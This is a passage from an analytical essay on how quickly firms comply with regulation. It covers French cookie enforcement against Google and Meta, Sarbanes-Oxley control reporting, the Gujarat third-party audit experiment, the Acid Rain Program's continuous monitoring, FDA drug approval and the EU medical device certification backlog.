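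These figures make the French procedure look faster because they start with the first complaint. Counted from May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, Google took 47 months to add the button and Meta took 65 to ask for consent, so the difference shrinks to 18 months. Counted from the GDPR's adoption, the delays are six years and seven and a half years. CNIL published guidelines in July 2019 saying that refusing cookies must be as easy as accepting them, replaced those guidelines in September 2020 after a court challenge, and gave websites until 1 April 2021 to adapt. The procedure was quick once it started, but CNIL waited nearly three years before using it on this point.

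### Was the button just cheaper?

Google had to add a button, while Meta had to ask permission for the advertising that funds its business. Perhaps Google acted sooner because it had less revenue at risk, and the procedure made little difference.

Companies that added a refusal button saw fewer people agree to tracking. CNIL cites an industry survey in which the consent rate on computers in France fell from 70% to 55% in the spring of 2021, so websites could track about a fifth fewer visitors. Nouwens and colleagues found an effect of similar size when they showed pop-ups to 40 people in the United States as they browsed. Taking the refusal button off the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Adding the button also wasn't trivial to engineer, if Google's own account is right. Adhya wrote that the company had to rebuild the way cookies worked on its sites.

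But Google almost certainly had less at stake than Meta. It showed the new choice only to people who were signed out or browsing in private mode, whereas Meta's case concerned every European with a Facebook or Instagram account.

How much this matters depends on the stage of the case, and after the decision it probably matters a good deal. Meta had three months to comply in both of its cases. It added the cookie button on time, but took ten months to ask for consent to advertising and tried another legal ground first. Since the firm and the deadline were the same, the obvious explanation is the value of what Meta had to give up. The French order also set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, which may have hurried the cookie change.

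How much a firm has to lose explains less of the delay before the decision. A firm with more at stake will argue harder and may drag out an investigation, and the legal question about Meta's contract was more difficult than counting clicks in Google's case. But Google also fought hard, and gained only a few weeks' delay. Much of Meta's delay came from steps that Google's case didn't have. The Irish regulator took more than three years to produce a draft decision, and resolving its disagreement with other regulators took another 14 months.

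Another French case better tests whether a firm will give up advertising data quickly. In December 2022 CNIL fined Voodoo, a mobile games publisher, €3 million for using a technical identifier on people's phones for advertising without their consent, and ordered it to start asking within three months. CNIL closed the order in July 2023, according to its *Mobile games* (2023). So a firm that wanted the data for advertising could change within months of an order, though Voodoo is far smaller than Meta and had less power to resist.

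A regulator can be slow even when it acts alone. In August 2022 noyb complained to CNIL about adverts that Google placed between emails in Gmail. CNIL also examined the cookies that Google set when people created accounts, and fined the company €325 million on 1 September 2025, according to *French SA*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board. The purely national procedure took three years. The investigator's report alone took 23 months, and CNIL (2025) lists four rounds of written argument over the next nine months. In the 2021 case, CNIL went from report to decision in four months.

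The French procedure has taken between about nine months and three years, while the European cross-border procedure took more than four and a half years in Meta's case. With so few cases, the size of the difference is uncertain. But the cross-border procedure added a stage at which other regulators could reopen the whole question, and that stage alone lasted longer than CNIL's entire 2021 case against Google.

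The fines were small for companies of this size. Google's €150 million fine was less than 0.1% of the 2020 revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. The legal maximum was 2%, or more than $3.6 billion. Google complained that CNIL had never explained how it calculates fines. CNIL answered that it didn't have to, partly because a firm that could predict the fine could compare it with the profit from breaking the law. The prospect of a larger fine next time, from a regulator that had now punished Google twice in 13 months, probably mattered more than the €150 million.

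### From two companies to thousands of websites

CNIL has dealt with only a few dozen cookie cases, so its effect on most websites depends on whether those cases deter other firms. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 countries to reconstruct what visitors would have seen between 2018 and 2024. One of the researchers works for CNIL.

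Researchers followed 2,479 websites that showed a cookie banner throughout the study. The share of these banners that let visitors refuse as well as accept rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024. If compliance means that half of these websites let visitors refuse, they had still not complied more than eight years after the GDPR was adopted. The percentages are rough because the archive method caught only about half of the banners that the researchers found by hand, but the upward trend is probably real.

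The timing in France suggests that the fines mattered more than the guidance. Dimova and colleagues found that more French cookie banners offered a way to refuse after the fines on Google and Facebook. By March 2022 the increase equalled about 16% of the banners that had lacked this option, and by September a further 22%, after Google had announced its redesign. They saw no comparable rise after CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or after the period for adapting to it ended in the spring of 2021.

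The French sample contains only 81 banners, so this evidence is weaker than it appears from the percentages. CNIL also gave a very different account in its decision against Google, writing that hundreds of thousands of websites had already added a way to refuse cookies by the end of 2021. Both accounts could be true if the sites in the sample were slower than the rest, but the difference leaves some doubt about how much effect the fines had.

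A comparison of 23 countries points the other way. Those with published guidance had more banners with a way to refuse (a correlation of 0.62). The correlation with the number of enforcement cases was weaker, at 0.42.

| Country | Banners with a way to refuse, 2024 | Cookie cases | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 60.6% | 15 | none listed |
| Spain | 43.2% | 74 | €37 million |
| Slovakia | 42.7% | none listed | none listed |
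| France | 42.0% | 43 | €645 million |
| Poland | 20.3% | 2 | €40,000 |
| Lithuania | 14.1% | none listed | none listed |

Denmark did best with no listed fines, and Slovakia matched France with no listed cases. Dimova and colleagues suggest that Slovakia, whose regulator has been inactive, benefited from enforcement in other countries. A French decision, for example, led Google to redesign its banners across Europe. If enforcement in one country also changes what firms do in others, comparing countries will understate its effect. Guidance may also look more effective than it is, because active regulators are more likely to issue it.

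Private pressure also worked. In May 2021, noyb wrote to the owners of about 500 websites that used OneTrust, one of the largest consent platforms, before filing formal complaints. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed their problems. That is well below the response rate to the FDA's early warning letters, but noyb could not fine anyone.

Regulators might have moved faster by going after the platforms that supply consent banners. Nouwens and colleagues recommended this in 2020, because one change to a platform's settings could correct thousands of banners. Three platforms now supply more than 60% of the websites that use one. Regulators mostly pursued website owners instead, and Dimova and colleagues found that the platforms barely reacted to enforcement. In 2024, about 55% of the banners from one large platform, Cookiebot, offered a way to refuse, compared with 13% from another, Cookies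 Consent, and 27% of those that website owners built themselves.

The law requires more than a way to refuse. A 2025 study by Nouwens and others, cited by Dimova and colleagues, found that 15% of consent pop-ups on the 10,000 most popular websites met minimal requirements. That is close to the 2019 figure of 11.8%, although the samples differ too much to show a trend.

*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, reports that many sites go on collecting data after a visitor has refused. CNIL fined the telecoms company Orange €50 million in November 2024, partly over its website's handling of cookies after users withdrew their consent. The regulator closed its order against Orange ten months later, according to CNIL's *Closure of the injunction issued against ORANGE* (2025). A researcher who counts buttons would record a site that ignores refusals as compliant,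 so the banner figures are best read as an upper limit on how many firms have changed their conduct.

### A time limit for regulators

Fines are no longer rare. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, an online database, lists 3,072 of them, including 74 from France. The total includes at least one fine imposed under other rules, CNIL's fine on Google under the French cookie rules. CNIL has continued to fine firms over cookies. It fined the fashion retailer Shein €150 million in September 2025, as Privacy Laws & Business reports in *CNIL fines Google €325 million and Shein €150 million*, and the magazine publisher Condé Nast €750,000 that November.

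The EU has also tried to speed up the cross-border procedure. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes the delays to differences in how national regulators run their cases. Regulation 2025/2518, which the EU published in December 2025, gives regulators common rules on which complaints to accept and when to hear each side. It also sets time limits of 15 months for a normal investigation and 12 for a simple one, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*, although regulators can extend the limit in complex cases.

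If regulators had met a 15-month limit in Meta's case, the investigation would have ended in about August 2019, more than two years before the Irish draft. But the case would probably have qualified for an extension. The limit also would not have shortened the ten months after the decision, during which Meta moved from one legal ground to another.

As with the American deadlines for toxic air standards, the time limit may work better if somebody is ready to go to court when a regulator misses it. Campaign groups such as noyb could bring those cases in Europe.

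The reform doesn't apply to national cases, so it would not have shortened CNIL's three-year investigation of Gmail. The law firm Matheson notes that the reform covers only cases opened or lodged after 2 April 2027, so it won't speed up complaints that are already waiting. The first investigations under the 15-month limit therefore don't have to end until July 2028, more than ten years after the GDPR began to apply.

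## Audits and personal certification

European privacy regulators can investigate only a small share of the websites they supervise. Legislators can partly get around this limit through management-based regulation, which makes firms examine themselves. A firm must identify its own risks, plan how to control them and check that the plan works, and often a named person must sign for the result. The law leaves the choice of measures, and usually the outcome, to the firm. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, call the government a "meta-regulator" in this arrangement because it oversees how firms regulate themselves.

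Carrigan and Harrington explain that the approach suits industries where results are hard to measure, firms differ widely and technology changes quickly. For example, nobody can measure the chance that an oil well will blow out next year. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, American regulators therefore made offshore operators assess their risks, write plans to reduce them and submit those plans to independent auditors.

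### From a signature to a change in conduct

A duty to sign may speed up change because it gives one person a reason to act before a regulator arrives. Take the pan maker that saves $60,000 a year by not testing and faces a 10% chance of a $400,000 fine, and suppose its chief executive owns 5% of the firm. The executive's share of the saving is $3,000 and the share of the expected fine is $2,000, so the firm doesn't test. Now the law makes the executive certify that the firm tests its pans, with a personal fine of L for a false certificate and the same 10% chance of getting caught. Testing becomes the better choice when

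0.10 × ($20,000 + L) > $3,000,

which means when L is above $10,000. To get the same result without the certificate, the regulator would have to raise the fine on the company by $200,000.

An executive who has to sign a certification will probably want evidence first. Managers then need staff to run tests and record the results. Those records make later inspections quicker and breaches harder to hide, which further raises the chance of a penalty.

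But any of these steps can produce only paperwork. The executive can sign without asking questions, and the new staff can spend their time filling in forms. Carrigan and Harrington point out that some of these laws don't require firms to carry out their own plans, and that regulators struggle to judge good management across very different firms.

There is some evidence that requiring firms to plan changes what they do, at least for a time. Carrigan and Harrington cite a 2007 study by Lori Bennear of American states that required plants to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Emissions in those states were 30% lower than they would otherwise have been, but the difference had disappeared after six years. Those plants may have returned to their old practices, or plants in other states may have caught up.

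### Thirty days to sign

The best-known law of this kind is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President Bush signed on 30 July 2002 after accounting scandals destroyed the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The act gave the SEC until 29 August to issue rules requiring chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' reports, and the rules took effect that day, according to the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002). Another section of the act required a second certificate, which needed no SEC rule and applied immediately, as the law firm FaegreBD (2002) told its clients.

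The SEC later took more than 12 years to write the clawback rule. For the certification rule in 2002, it had a deadline, Congress had put most of the certificate's content into the statute, and the agency had already proposed a similar rule in June. The scope was also clear, since the duty covered every company that files regular reports with the SEC, including foreign ones.

Executives were quick to sign statements vouching for their companies' accounts. In June 2002, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC ordered the heads of the largest companies to swear to their accounts. By late August it had checked 691 of these statements and found that 16 companies had not provided what it required, so about 98% had complied within two months. But complying only meant signing a statement, which changed little for a company whose accounts were already honest.

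The certificate covers what the signatory knows, so executives could benefit from not asking questions. The SEC's rules limit this by also requiring them to certify that the company has adequate procedures for getting important information to them. Two lawyers, Rosenthal and Nussbaum, expected many companies to need immediate work on those procedures before their executives could sign. Such work would have changed conduct within weeks of enactment, but outsiders couldn't see how much of it was done.

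### What companies reported about their controls

There is better evidence on another part of the act, section 404, which covers internal controls. These are the checks that keep a company's accounts correct, such as having one employee approve a payment and another make it. Managers must report each year on whether the controls work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion.

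Larger companies began reporting on their internal financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in late 2004, about 28 months after enactment. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for smaller companies, whose managers first had to report for financial years ending after 15 December 2007. In 2010, Congress exempted these smaller companies from the requirement that an auditor also assess their controls, which had not yet taken effect for them.

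The table, from Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023), gives the share of reports that found a company's controls ineffective because of at least one serious weakness.

| Fiscal year | Larger companies, auditor's report | First-time auditor's reports only | Smaller companies, managers' report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 15.8% | 15.8% | n/a |
| 2005 | 12.5% | 17.1% | n/a |
| 2006 | 9.7% | 10.3% | n/a |
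| 2007 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 26.0% |
| 2008 | 5.9% | 13.9% | 28.6% |
| 2009 | 4.0% | 9.0% | 30.7% |
| 2010 | 3.5% | 11.7% | 32.3% |
| 2011 | 4.3% | 13.9% | 34.5% |
| 2012 | 4.2% | 6.0% | 36.6% |
| 2013 | 4.8% | 12.8% | 39.2% |
| 2014 | 6.0% | 14.5% | 40.8% |
| 2015 | 6.2% | 13.9% | 39.1% |
| 2016 | 6.7% | 16.5% | 39.1% |
| 2017 | 5.3% | 10.3% | 40.2% |
| 2018 | 6.7% | 17.1% | 41.5% |
| 2019 | 6.8% | 23.5% | 40.8% |
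| 2020 | 4.7% | 20.4% | 38.2% |
| 2021 | 6.2% | 29.6% | 42.7% |
| 2022 | 7.6% | 28.0% | 39.9% |

Nobody measured controls in this way before 2004, so we can't calculate a compliance gap from these figures. More than four fifths of the larger companies passed the first time, and some of them would have passed in 2002. But the share with serious weaknesses halved within three years of the first reports and had fallen by more than three quarters by 2010.

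### Better controls or quieter reports

The fall could mean that companies repaired their controls, or that auditors became less willing to report weaknesses. The law firm Cooley (2018) leans towards the first explanation, arguing that the auditor's opinion imposed some discipline.

Among companies reporting for the first time, the failure rate fell by only about a quarter between 2004 and 2010, while the overall rate fell by 78%. If auditors had become more lenient with everyone, first-time reporters should have benefited as much as the rest. Most of the improvement therefore came from companies that had reported before, as one would expect if they were fixing what the auditors found. The difference could also arise because auditors are more lenient with clients they have known for longer, or because newly listed companies had become worse.

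Of the companies that reported ineffective controls in 2004 but not in 2005, 82% reported effective controls in 2005 and 18% filed no report. Weak companies leaving the stock market was therefore not the main reason that reports of ineffective controls disappeared.

The rise after 2010 suggests that some of the earlier fall came from weaknesses going unreported. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors. An earlier edition of Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* attributes the rise between 2010 and 2016 partly to pressure from the PCAOB and other regulators. If inspectors made auditors report more weaknesses, auditors had presumably been missing or excusing some of them in 2010. If such weaknesses made up the whole rise, from 3.5% to 6.7%, underreporting would explain 3.2 points of the earlier 12.3-point fall, or about a quarter.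 This assumes that auditors were as thorough in 2004 as in 2016. Better controls therefore probably explain most of the fall.

Smaller companies, which had no auditor's opinion on their controls, did not improve. The share reporting ineffective controls rose from 26% in 2007 to about 40% and stayed there. The lack of an auditor's opinion may explain only part of the difference between smaller and larger companies, because the groups differ in other ways. Small companies have fewer accountants, and the better companies tend to leave the group as they grow. Audit Analytics found that companies growing into the audit duty were better prepared than small companies as a whole. Movement between the groups also affects the figures for larger companies. In April 2020, the SEC changed its definitions so that more companies could file only a managers' report, which may explain part of that year's drop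 from 6.8% to 4.7%.

Many small companies report the same problem every year. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures* found that 76% of managers' reports of ineffective controls in fiscal 2025 came from companies that had also reported them the year before. Almost 84% of the unfavourable reports mentioned too few accounting staff or too little training. Having to report the shortage every year was not enough to make these companies hire or train the people they needed.

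A rule that the SEC proposed in May 2026 could provide a better test. It would exempt most listed companies from the auditor's check of their internal controls, though managers would still have to report on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). Many of these companies are already exempt, and the SEC estimates that 26.7% of companies would be newly exempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. If the rule takes effect, counting how many newly exempt companies later have to correct their accounts would be more useful than relying on their managers' reports, because managers could report fewer weaknesses even as controls got worse.

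### Who pays the auditor

Companies covered by Sarbanes-Oxley choose and pay their own auditors, as employers do under New York's Local Law 144. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than taking the measurements cost. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them.

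*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new audit system. They chose each of these plants' auditors at random and paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures matched the engineers'.

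Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. For 73% of the plants, auditors reported readings just below the limit, which would pass without looking suspicious. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. Random assignment, central payment and re-checks were introduced together, so the researchers couldn't separate their effects. However, reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

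Plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Standard deviations put different pollutants on a common scale. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports the fall as 28%. Almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. A few very high readings under the old system accounted for part of the average fall, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They considered the high readings genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

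The share of readings within the legal limit was 57% under the old system and less than three percentage points higher under the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. The reform reduced pollution, but if compliance means meeting the limit, it did almost nothing to improve compliance in two years.

The worst polluters were the ones that cleaned up because honest audits raised the expected penalty mainly for them, as the deterrence model predicts. When inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% above the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

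Gujarat's regulator took several years to act on the results. It approved the changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to the research funder 3ie. That March, software began to assign auditors at random across the state. India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, also provide for random assignment (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, on the legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that the rules leave gaps in transparency and in the division of authority.

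Financial audits would be harder to reform in this way because an auditor needs time to learn a large company's books. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. They also note that three former heads of the SEC supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Sarbanes-Oxley did not require it.

### Compliance for show

Some legal scholars doubt that internal procedures change conduct at all. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) describes how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws were vague about what employers had to do, so they created grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Their lawyers and managers came to treat these as compliance, and eventually judges did too. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, found that judges tended to infer from the mere presence of such procedures that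 an employer did not discriminate. This theory is called symbolic compliance because the procedure stands in for the conduct that the law was meant to produce.

Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, extends the argument to American environmental, securities and health care law, which reduces or removes a firm's liability if the firm has an "effective" compliance programme. Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct. A court can easily see that a firm has a hotline and a training course, but has much more trouble telling whether they work. A firm can therefore protect itself from penalties without changing much else.

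Gujarat's old audits were largely symbolic. Plants filed the reports for more than a decade while many of them broke the pollution limits. Those limits were exact numbers, so vague law wasn't the cause. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and mostly ignored them. An experiment kept the audit requirement but changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, and false reports fell by four fifths. Audits can therefore be more than symbolic when the audited firm doesn't control them and the regulator acts on what they find.

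In a review of *Working Law*, Krawiec lists three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and lawyers or other intermediaries who interpret the rules for firms. Sarbanes-Oxley meets the first and third, because the meaning of "effective" controls is open to argument and companies rely on lawyers and auditors to settle it. It only partly meets the second, because false accounts are sometimes discovered and the company has to correct them. Requiring an executive to sign also increases that executive's liability, whereas the programmes Krawiec criticises reduce the firm's.

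About 40% of the smaller companies report each year that their controls don't work. This doesn't fit the theory of symbolic compliance, because a company that wanted a procedure only for show would be unlikely to disclose that. The smaller companies are complying with the duty to report, apparently with some honesty, but most of those with weak controls still have them a year later.

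## Continuous monitoring and approval before sale

A small company can report weak financial controls every year and stay listed on the stock market. Some laws are stricter. Under continuous monitoring, an instrument continuously records what a firm does, so a breach shows up almost at once. Approval before sale requires a firm to satisfy a regulator or an official certifier before it can sell a product. This is a stronger power than the early access the US government has to some new AI models, because a regulator with doubts can keep the product off the market.

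### How often large plants break the rules

In *Next Generation Compliance* (2022), Cynthia Giles, who ran EPA's enforcement office from 2009 to 2017, argues that a rule's design affects compliance more than later enforcement does. When she asked people, including career environmental specialists, to guess how common serious violations were, they usually said 5% to 10%. Her own figure is at least 25% for most rules, and 50% to 70% at large facilities for many of the rules that matter most to health.

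Part of her evidence is the round of random EPA inspections that Coglianese also cites. Besides checking compliance with the hazardous waste and water rules, EPA checked makers of ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, and found that 49% broke the rules on toxic air pollution. These figures include minor violations, and each covers one rule in one industry.

Giles also reports that EPA reached settlements with companies that own more than 95% of American oil refining capacity, and that EPA or the Sierra Club sued 18 of the 25 largest coal power companies. These figures add up cases over many years, and a company with twenty plants counts as a violator if one of them broke the law, so they aren't violation rates. But they are hard to reconcile with the common belief that only small companies break the law.

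A well-designed rule can be very simple. Since 2000, 17 people in the United States have died after accidentally drinking paraquat, a weedkiller that users had poured into drinks bottles. Warnings had not solved the problem, so in 2016 the EPA required containers that release the liquid only into spraying equipment, which means inspectors don't have to catch people pouring it into bottles.

But making breaches visible does not always stop them. About 7,000 large factories and sewage plants discharge into American waters under permits that set exact limits, and they must measure and report their own discharges, usually every month. Each year from 2013 to 2021, 72% to 75% of them reported at least one violation. For many years, 20% to 25% have had serious violations.

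### One allowance for every ton

The Acid Rain Program did much better. Congress created it in November 1990 to cut sulfur dioxide from coal-fired power plants, and it began in 1995. The law capped the plants' total emissions, and EPA issued one-ton allowances that utilities could buy and sell.

Meters in the chimneys measured the gas continuously, and each utility sent the readings to EPA every quarter in a standard electronic format. Software flagged gaps and inconsistencies, and EPA compared utilities with one another. At the end of the year, each utility needed one allowance for every ton it had emitted. A utility that fell short owed a penalty deliberately set above the price of an allowance, and had its emissions limit cut the following year. The federal rule in J. J. Keller's *72.9 Standard requirements* requires owners to pay this penalty "without demand", so EPA doesn't have to bring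 a case first. Failing to pay is a further breach under the statute reproduced in Justia's *Sec. 7651k*.

In the deterrence model, the meters bring the chance of a penalty close to 1, so the penalty only has to be a little higher than the price of an allowance. If an allowance costs $200, a penalty of $250 a ton is enough when offenders are sure to pay it. A regulator that caught one offender in ten would need a penalty of more than $2,000 a ton.

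A utility could still try to avoid detection by letting its meter fail. The rules therefore made it report an assumed figure for the missing hours, which was usually well above its real emissions and rose as more data went missing. Suppose a plant emits 10 tons an hour, its meter is down for 100 hours, and it has to report 15 tons an hour for that time. It then needs 500 extra allowances, which at $200 each cost $100,000, probably more than repairing the meter quickly.

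Measuring all the time also prevents tricks that depend on the timing or number of tests, such as Volkswagen's software. Under a 1989 American rule, a large drinking water system was in breach if more than 5% of its monthly samples contained certain bacteria, so it could sometimes avoid a breach by taking more samples. A system with 3 bad samples out of 40, or 7.5%, could take 25 more, and if they were all clean, its rate fell to 4.6%. Giles cites Bennear's estimate that this practice hid almost a third of would-be violations in Massachusetts.

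Giles puts compliance with the Acid Rain Program at over 99%, with very little enforcement. If compliance was that high from the first year, the four years before the programme began made up nearly all of the compliance gap. But the figure measures whether utilities held enough allowances, and a utility could buy them without changing anything at its own plants. Better evidence that utilities changed what they did is that, as a group, they cut emissions by the required amount on time.

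### Whether an easy pollutant explains the record

Sulfur dioxide from power plants is unusually easy to meter, because most of it comes from a limited number of large, similar chimneys. More than 95% of the emissions in the programme came from units with continuous meters. EPA has since found that a large majority of these meters produce valid data and that they are more accurate than the rules require. Regulators can't use continuous meters everywhere. For example, methane leaks from oil and gas equipment at more than a million sites, and Giles notes that reliable continuous monitoring does not yet exist for it.

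A programme can also fail when the pollutant is easy to meter. California ran a similar trading scheme, RECLAIM, with continuous meters, electronic reports and harsh assumptions about missing data. Its equipment malfunctioned early on, and the plants differed too much for a single method of calculating emissions. The state ended up auditing every facility every year. RECLAIM also had no automatic penalties, so officials had to pursue each violation separately, and cases ran well into the next year's compliance period.

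New Source Review, another part of the Clean Air Act, offers the most telling comparison because it covers the same coal plants and partly the same gas. A company needs a permit before it builds a large plant or substantially modifies an old one, but not for routine maintenance, and the permit requires modern pollution controls. Companies decided for themselves which kind of work they were doing and didn't have to tell the government. Many rebuilt their plants and called it maintenance. EPA and the Justice Department then spent two decades suing them one at a time.

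Giles takes this contrast as proof that the design of the rule matters and the culture of the company doesn't. The point about culture is convincing, since many of the same companies obeyed one rule and broke the other. But the two rules also differed greatly in cost. New controls under New Source Review often cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes over a billion. Under the Acid Rain Program, a company could buy allowances or switch to low-sulfur coal, which had become cheaper after the government deregulated the railways. Coal plants also complied well with later mercury limits, which were again monitored with continuous meters, but power companies told EPA that those limits had cost less than a quarter of what the agency expected. Low costs may therefore explain part of the good compliance with both the Acid Rain Program and the mercury limits.

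Giles's own figures also suggest that enforcement and publicity matter more than the thesis implies. Among smaller water dischargers in states with reliable data, the rate of serious violations fell from 60% in 2008 to 32% in 2015, after EPA and the New York Times drew attention to the problem, though the dischargers' duties had not changed much. Legal Planet adds that compliance is far worse in some states than in others and presumes that weak enforcement is the reason. Differences in industry between states could also explain some of that variation, but federal rules can't explain much of it because they apply in every state.

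*Fixing What's Wrong with Environmental Enforcement*, the Center for Progressive Reform's reply to the book, says nobody disputes that enforcement is central to regulation. Giles agrees that no programme can succeed without it, so the disagreement is about how much enforcement can achieve under a badly designed rule. The Acid Rain Program doesn't settle this, because its automatic penalty is itself a form of enforcement. A utility that is short of allowances owes money at once, whereas a sewage plant that reports a breach can wait to see whether anyone sues, and that difference probably matters as much as the meters.

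### New drugs and old ones

New Source Review required approval in advance, but it failed because companies could quietly decide that they didn't need approval. A company with a new medicine would find this much harder.

Since 1938, American companies have had to give FDA evidence that a new drug is safe. At first, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, although officials could delay a drug by asking for more data, according to FDA. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts that a newly hired reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it because the evidence was thin, despite intense pressure from the company on her and her superiors. Merrell meanwhile distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without approval. In late 1961 foreign officials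 linked it to severe birth defects, and FDA later identified 17 cases in the United States.

Congress responded with the drug amendments of October 1962, which abolished approval by default. A company now had to show through well-controlled studies that its drug worked and wait for FDA to approve it. It could no longer hand out an untested drug as Merrell had done. *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* explains that a sponsor had to send FDA its early results, including animal studies, and wait 30 days before testing a drug on people.

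As soon as the amendments took effect, they changed which new drugs companies could sell. A company couldn't sell a new drug without proof that it was effective, so FDA didn't have to find and prosecute companies that lacked proof. Many companies set up controlled clinical trials for the first time.

The same law required FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938, on evidence of safety alone, worked. About 4,000 of them were still on the market, and they stayed there during the review.

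| Date | Step in the review of older drugs | Years since enactment |
|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | Enactment | 0 |
| June 1966 | FDA commissions a review by outside experts | 4 |
| June 1969 | The experts finish | 7 |
| 1984 | FDA has completed 98% of the programme | 22 |
| August 2006 | 17 proceedings are still pending | 44 |
| April 2022 | FDA issues a final decision on a group of antispasmodic drugs | 60 |

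The 2006 figure comes from Karst's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (2016). A few proceedings, including one on amphetamines, were still open after 2022, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*.

The delay mattered to patients, because FDA eventually found that about a third of these drugs were ineffective. Part of the delay came from the volume of work, since thirty expert panels had to assess about 3,400 products with 16,000 approved uses. But the panels took only three years, and FDA then needed another fifteen to gather more data, hold hearings and fight companies in court. The maker of an old drug could keep selling it during the dispute, while the maker of a new drug lost sales with every month of delay. The agency, the industry and the standard of proof were the same for both, so this difference in incentives is probably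 the main reason the law worked at once for new drugs but took decades for old ones.

Old products can also help new ones avoid approval. An even larger number of drugs came onto the market without approval, as copies or close relatives of those under review. Power companies also had a reason to keep their exempt old plants running. When Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, it expected a coal plant to last 30 to 40 years, but by 1985 some were expected to last 60.

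### Too few certifiers in Europe

In its 2017 medical device regulation, the EU tried to hold old and new devices to the same stricter rules, and it set a deadline for devices already on sale to comply. Notified bodies do most of the checking. They are independent organisations that governments authorise, and manufacturers pay, to certify devices.

This design needs enough certifiers. If B existing products need approval, certifiers can handle K a year, and firms bring out A new ones each year, clearing the backlog takes

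B / (K − A) years.

Suppose the pan law required approval for 600 existing lines, certifiers could approve 150 lines a year, and makers launched 50 new ones a year. The backlog would take six years to clear, so a government that had allowed three would have to take safe but unapproved pans off the shelves or move the deadline. With twice as many certifiers, the backlog would clear in about two and a half years. If certifiers could approve only 50 lines a year, it would never clear.

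The EU moved the deadline several times. The device regulation has applied since May 2021, and a companion regulation on diagnostic tests since May 2022. According to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025), existing products now have until December 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on their type and risk. Even the earliest date is ten years after the EU adopted the rules. There were too few notified bodies at the start, though MedTech Dive reports that governments had designated 51 by October 2025. Many manufacturers were also unprepared, and each extension may have given them less reason to hurry.

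Legislators had little choice but to grant extensions once the backlog existed, because hospitals depend on the devices. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that when the rules began to apply, shortages appeared and manufacturers withdrew critical devices. It adds that the extensions have not solved the underlying problems. According to the European Parliament, one of these problems is that notified bodies interpret the requirements differently.

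In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform that would match the checks more closely to each device's risk. It would also end the fixed requirement to recertify every five years, as Trevino explains in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. National governments were still working through the text in June 2026, and the Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027. Some governments worry that a plan to cut fees for small manufacturers would weaken notified bodies' finances, which could worsen the shortage.

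### The price of waiting

Approval before sale delays good products as well as bad ones. Suppose a review takes a year and covers ten new drugs. Nine of them would each save 100 lives in that year, and the tenth would kill 2,000 people before anyone noticed. The review prevents those 2,000 deaths, but 900 people die because the good drugs are delayed. If the bad drug would have killed only 500, the review would do more harm than good.

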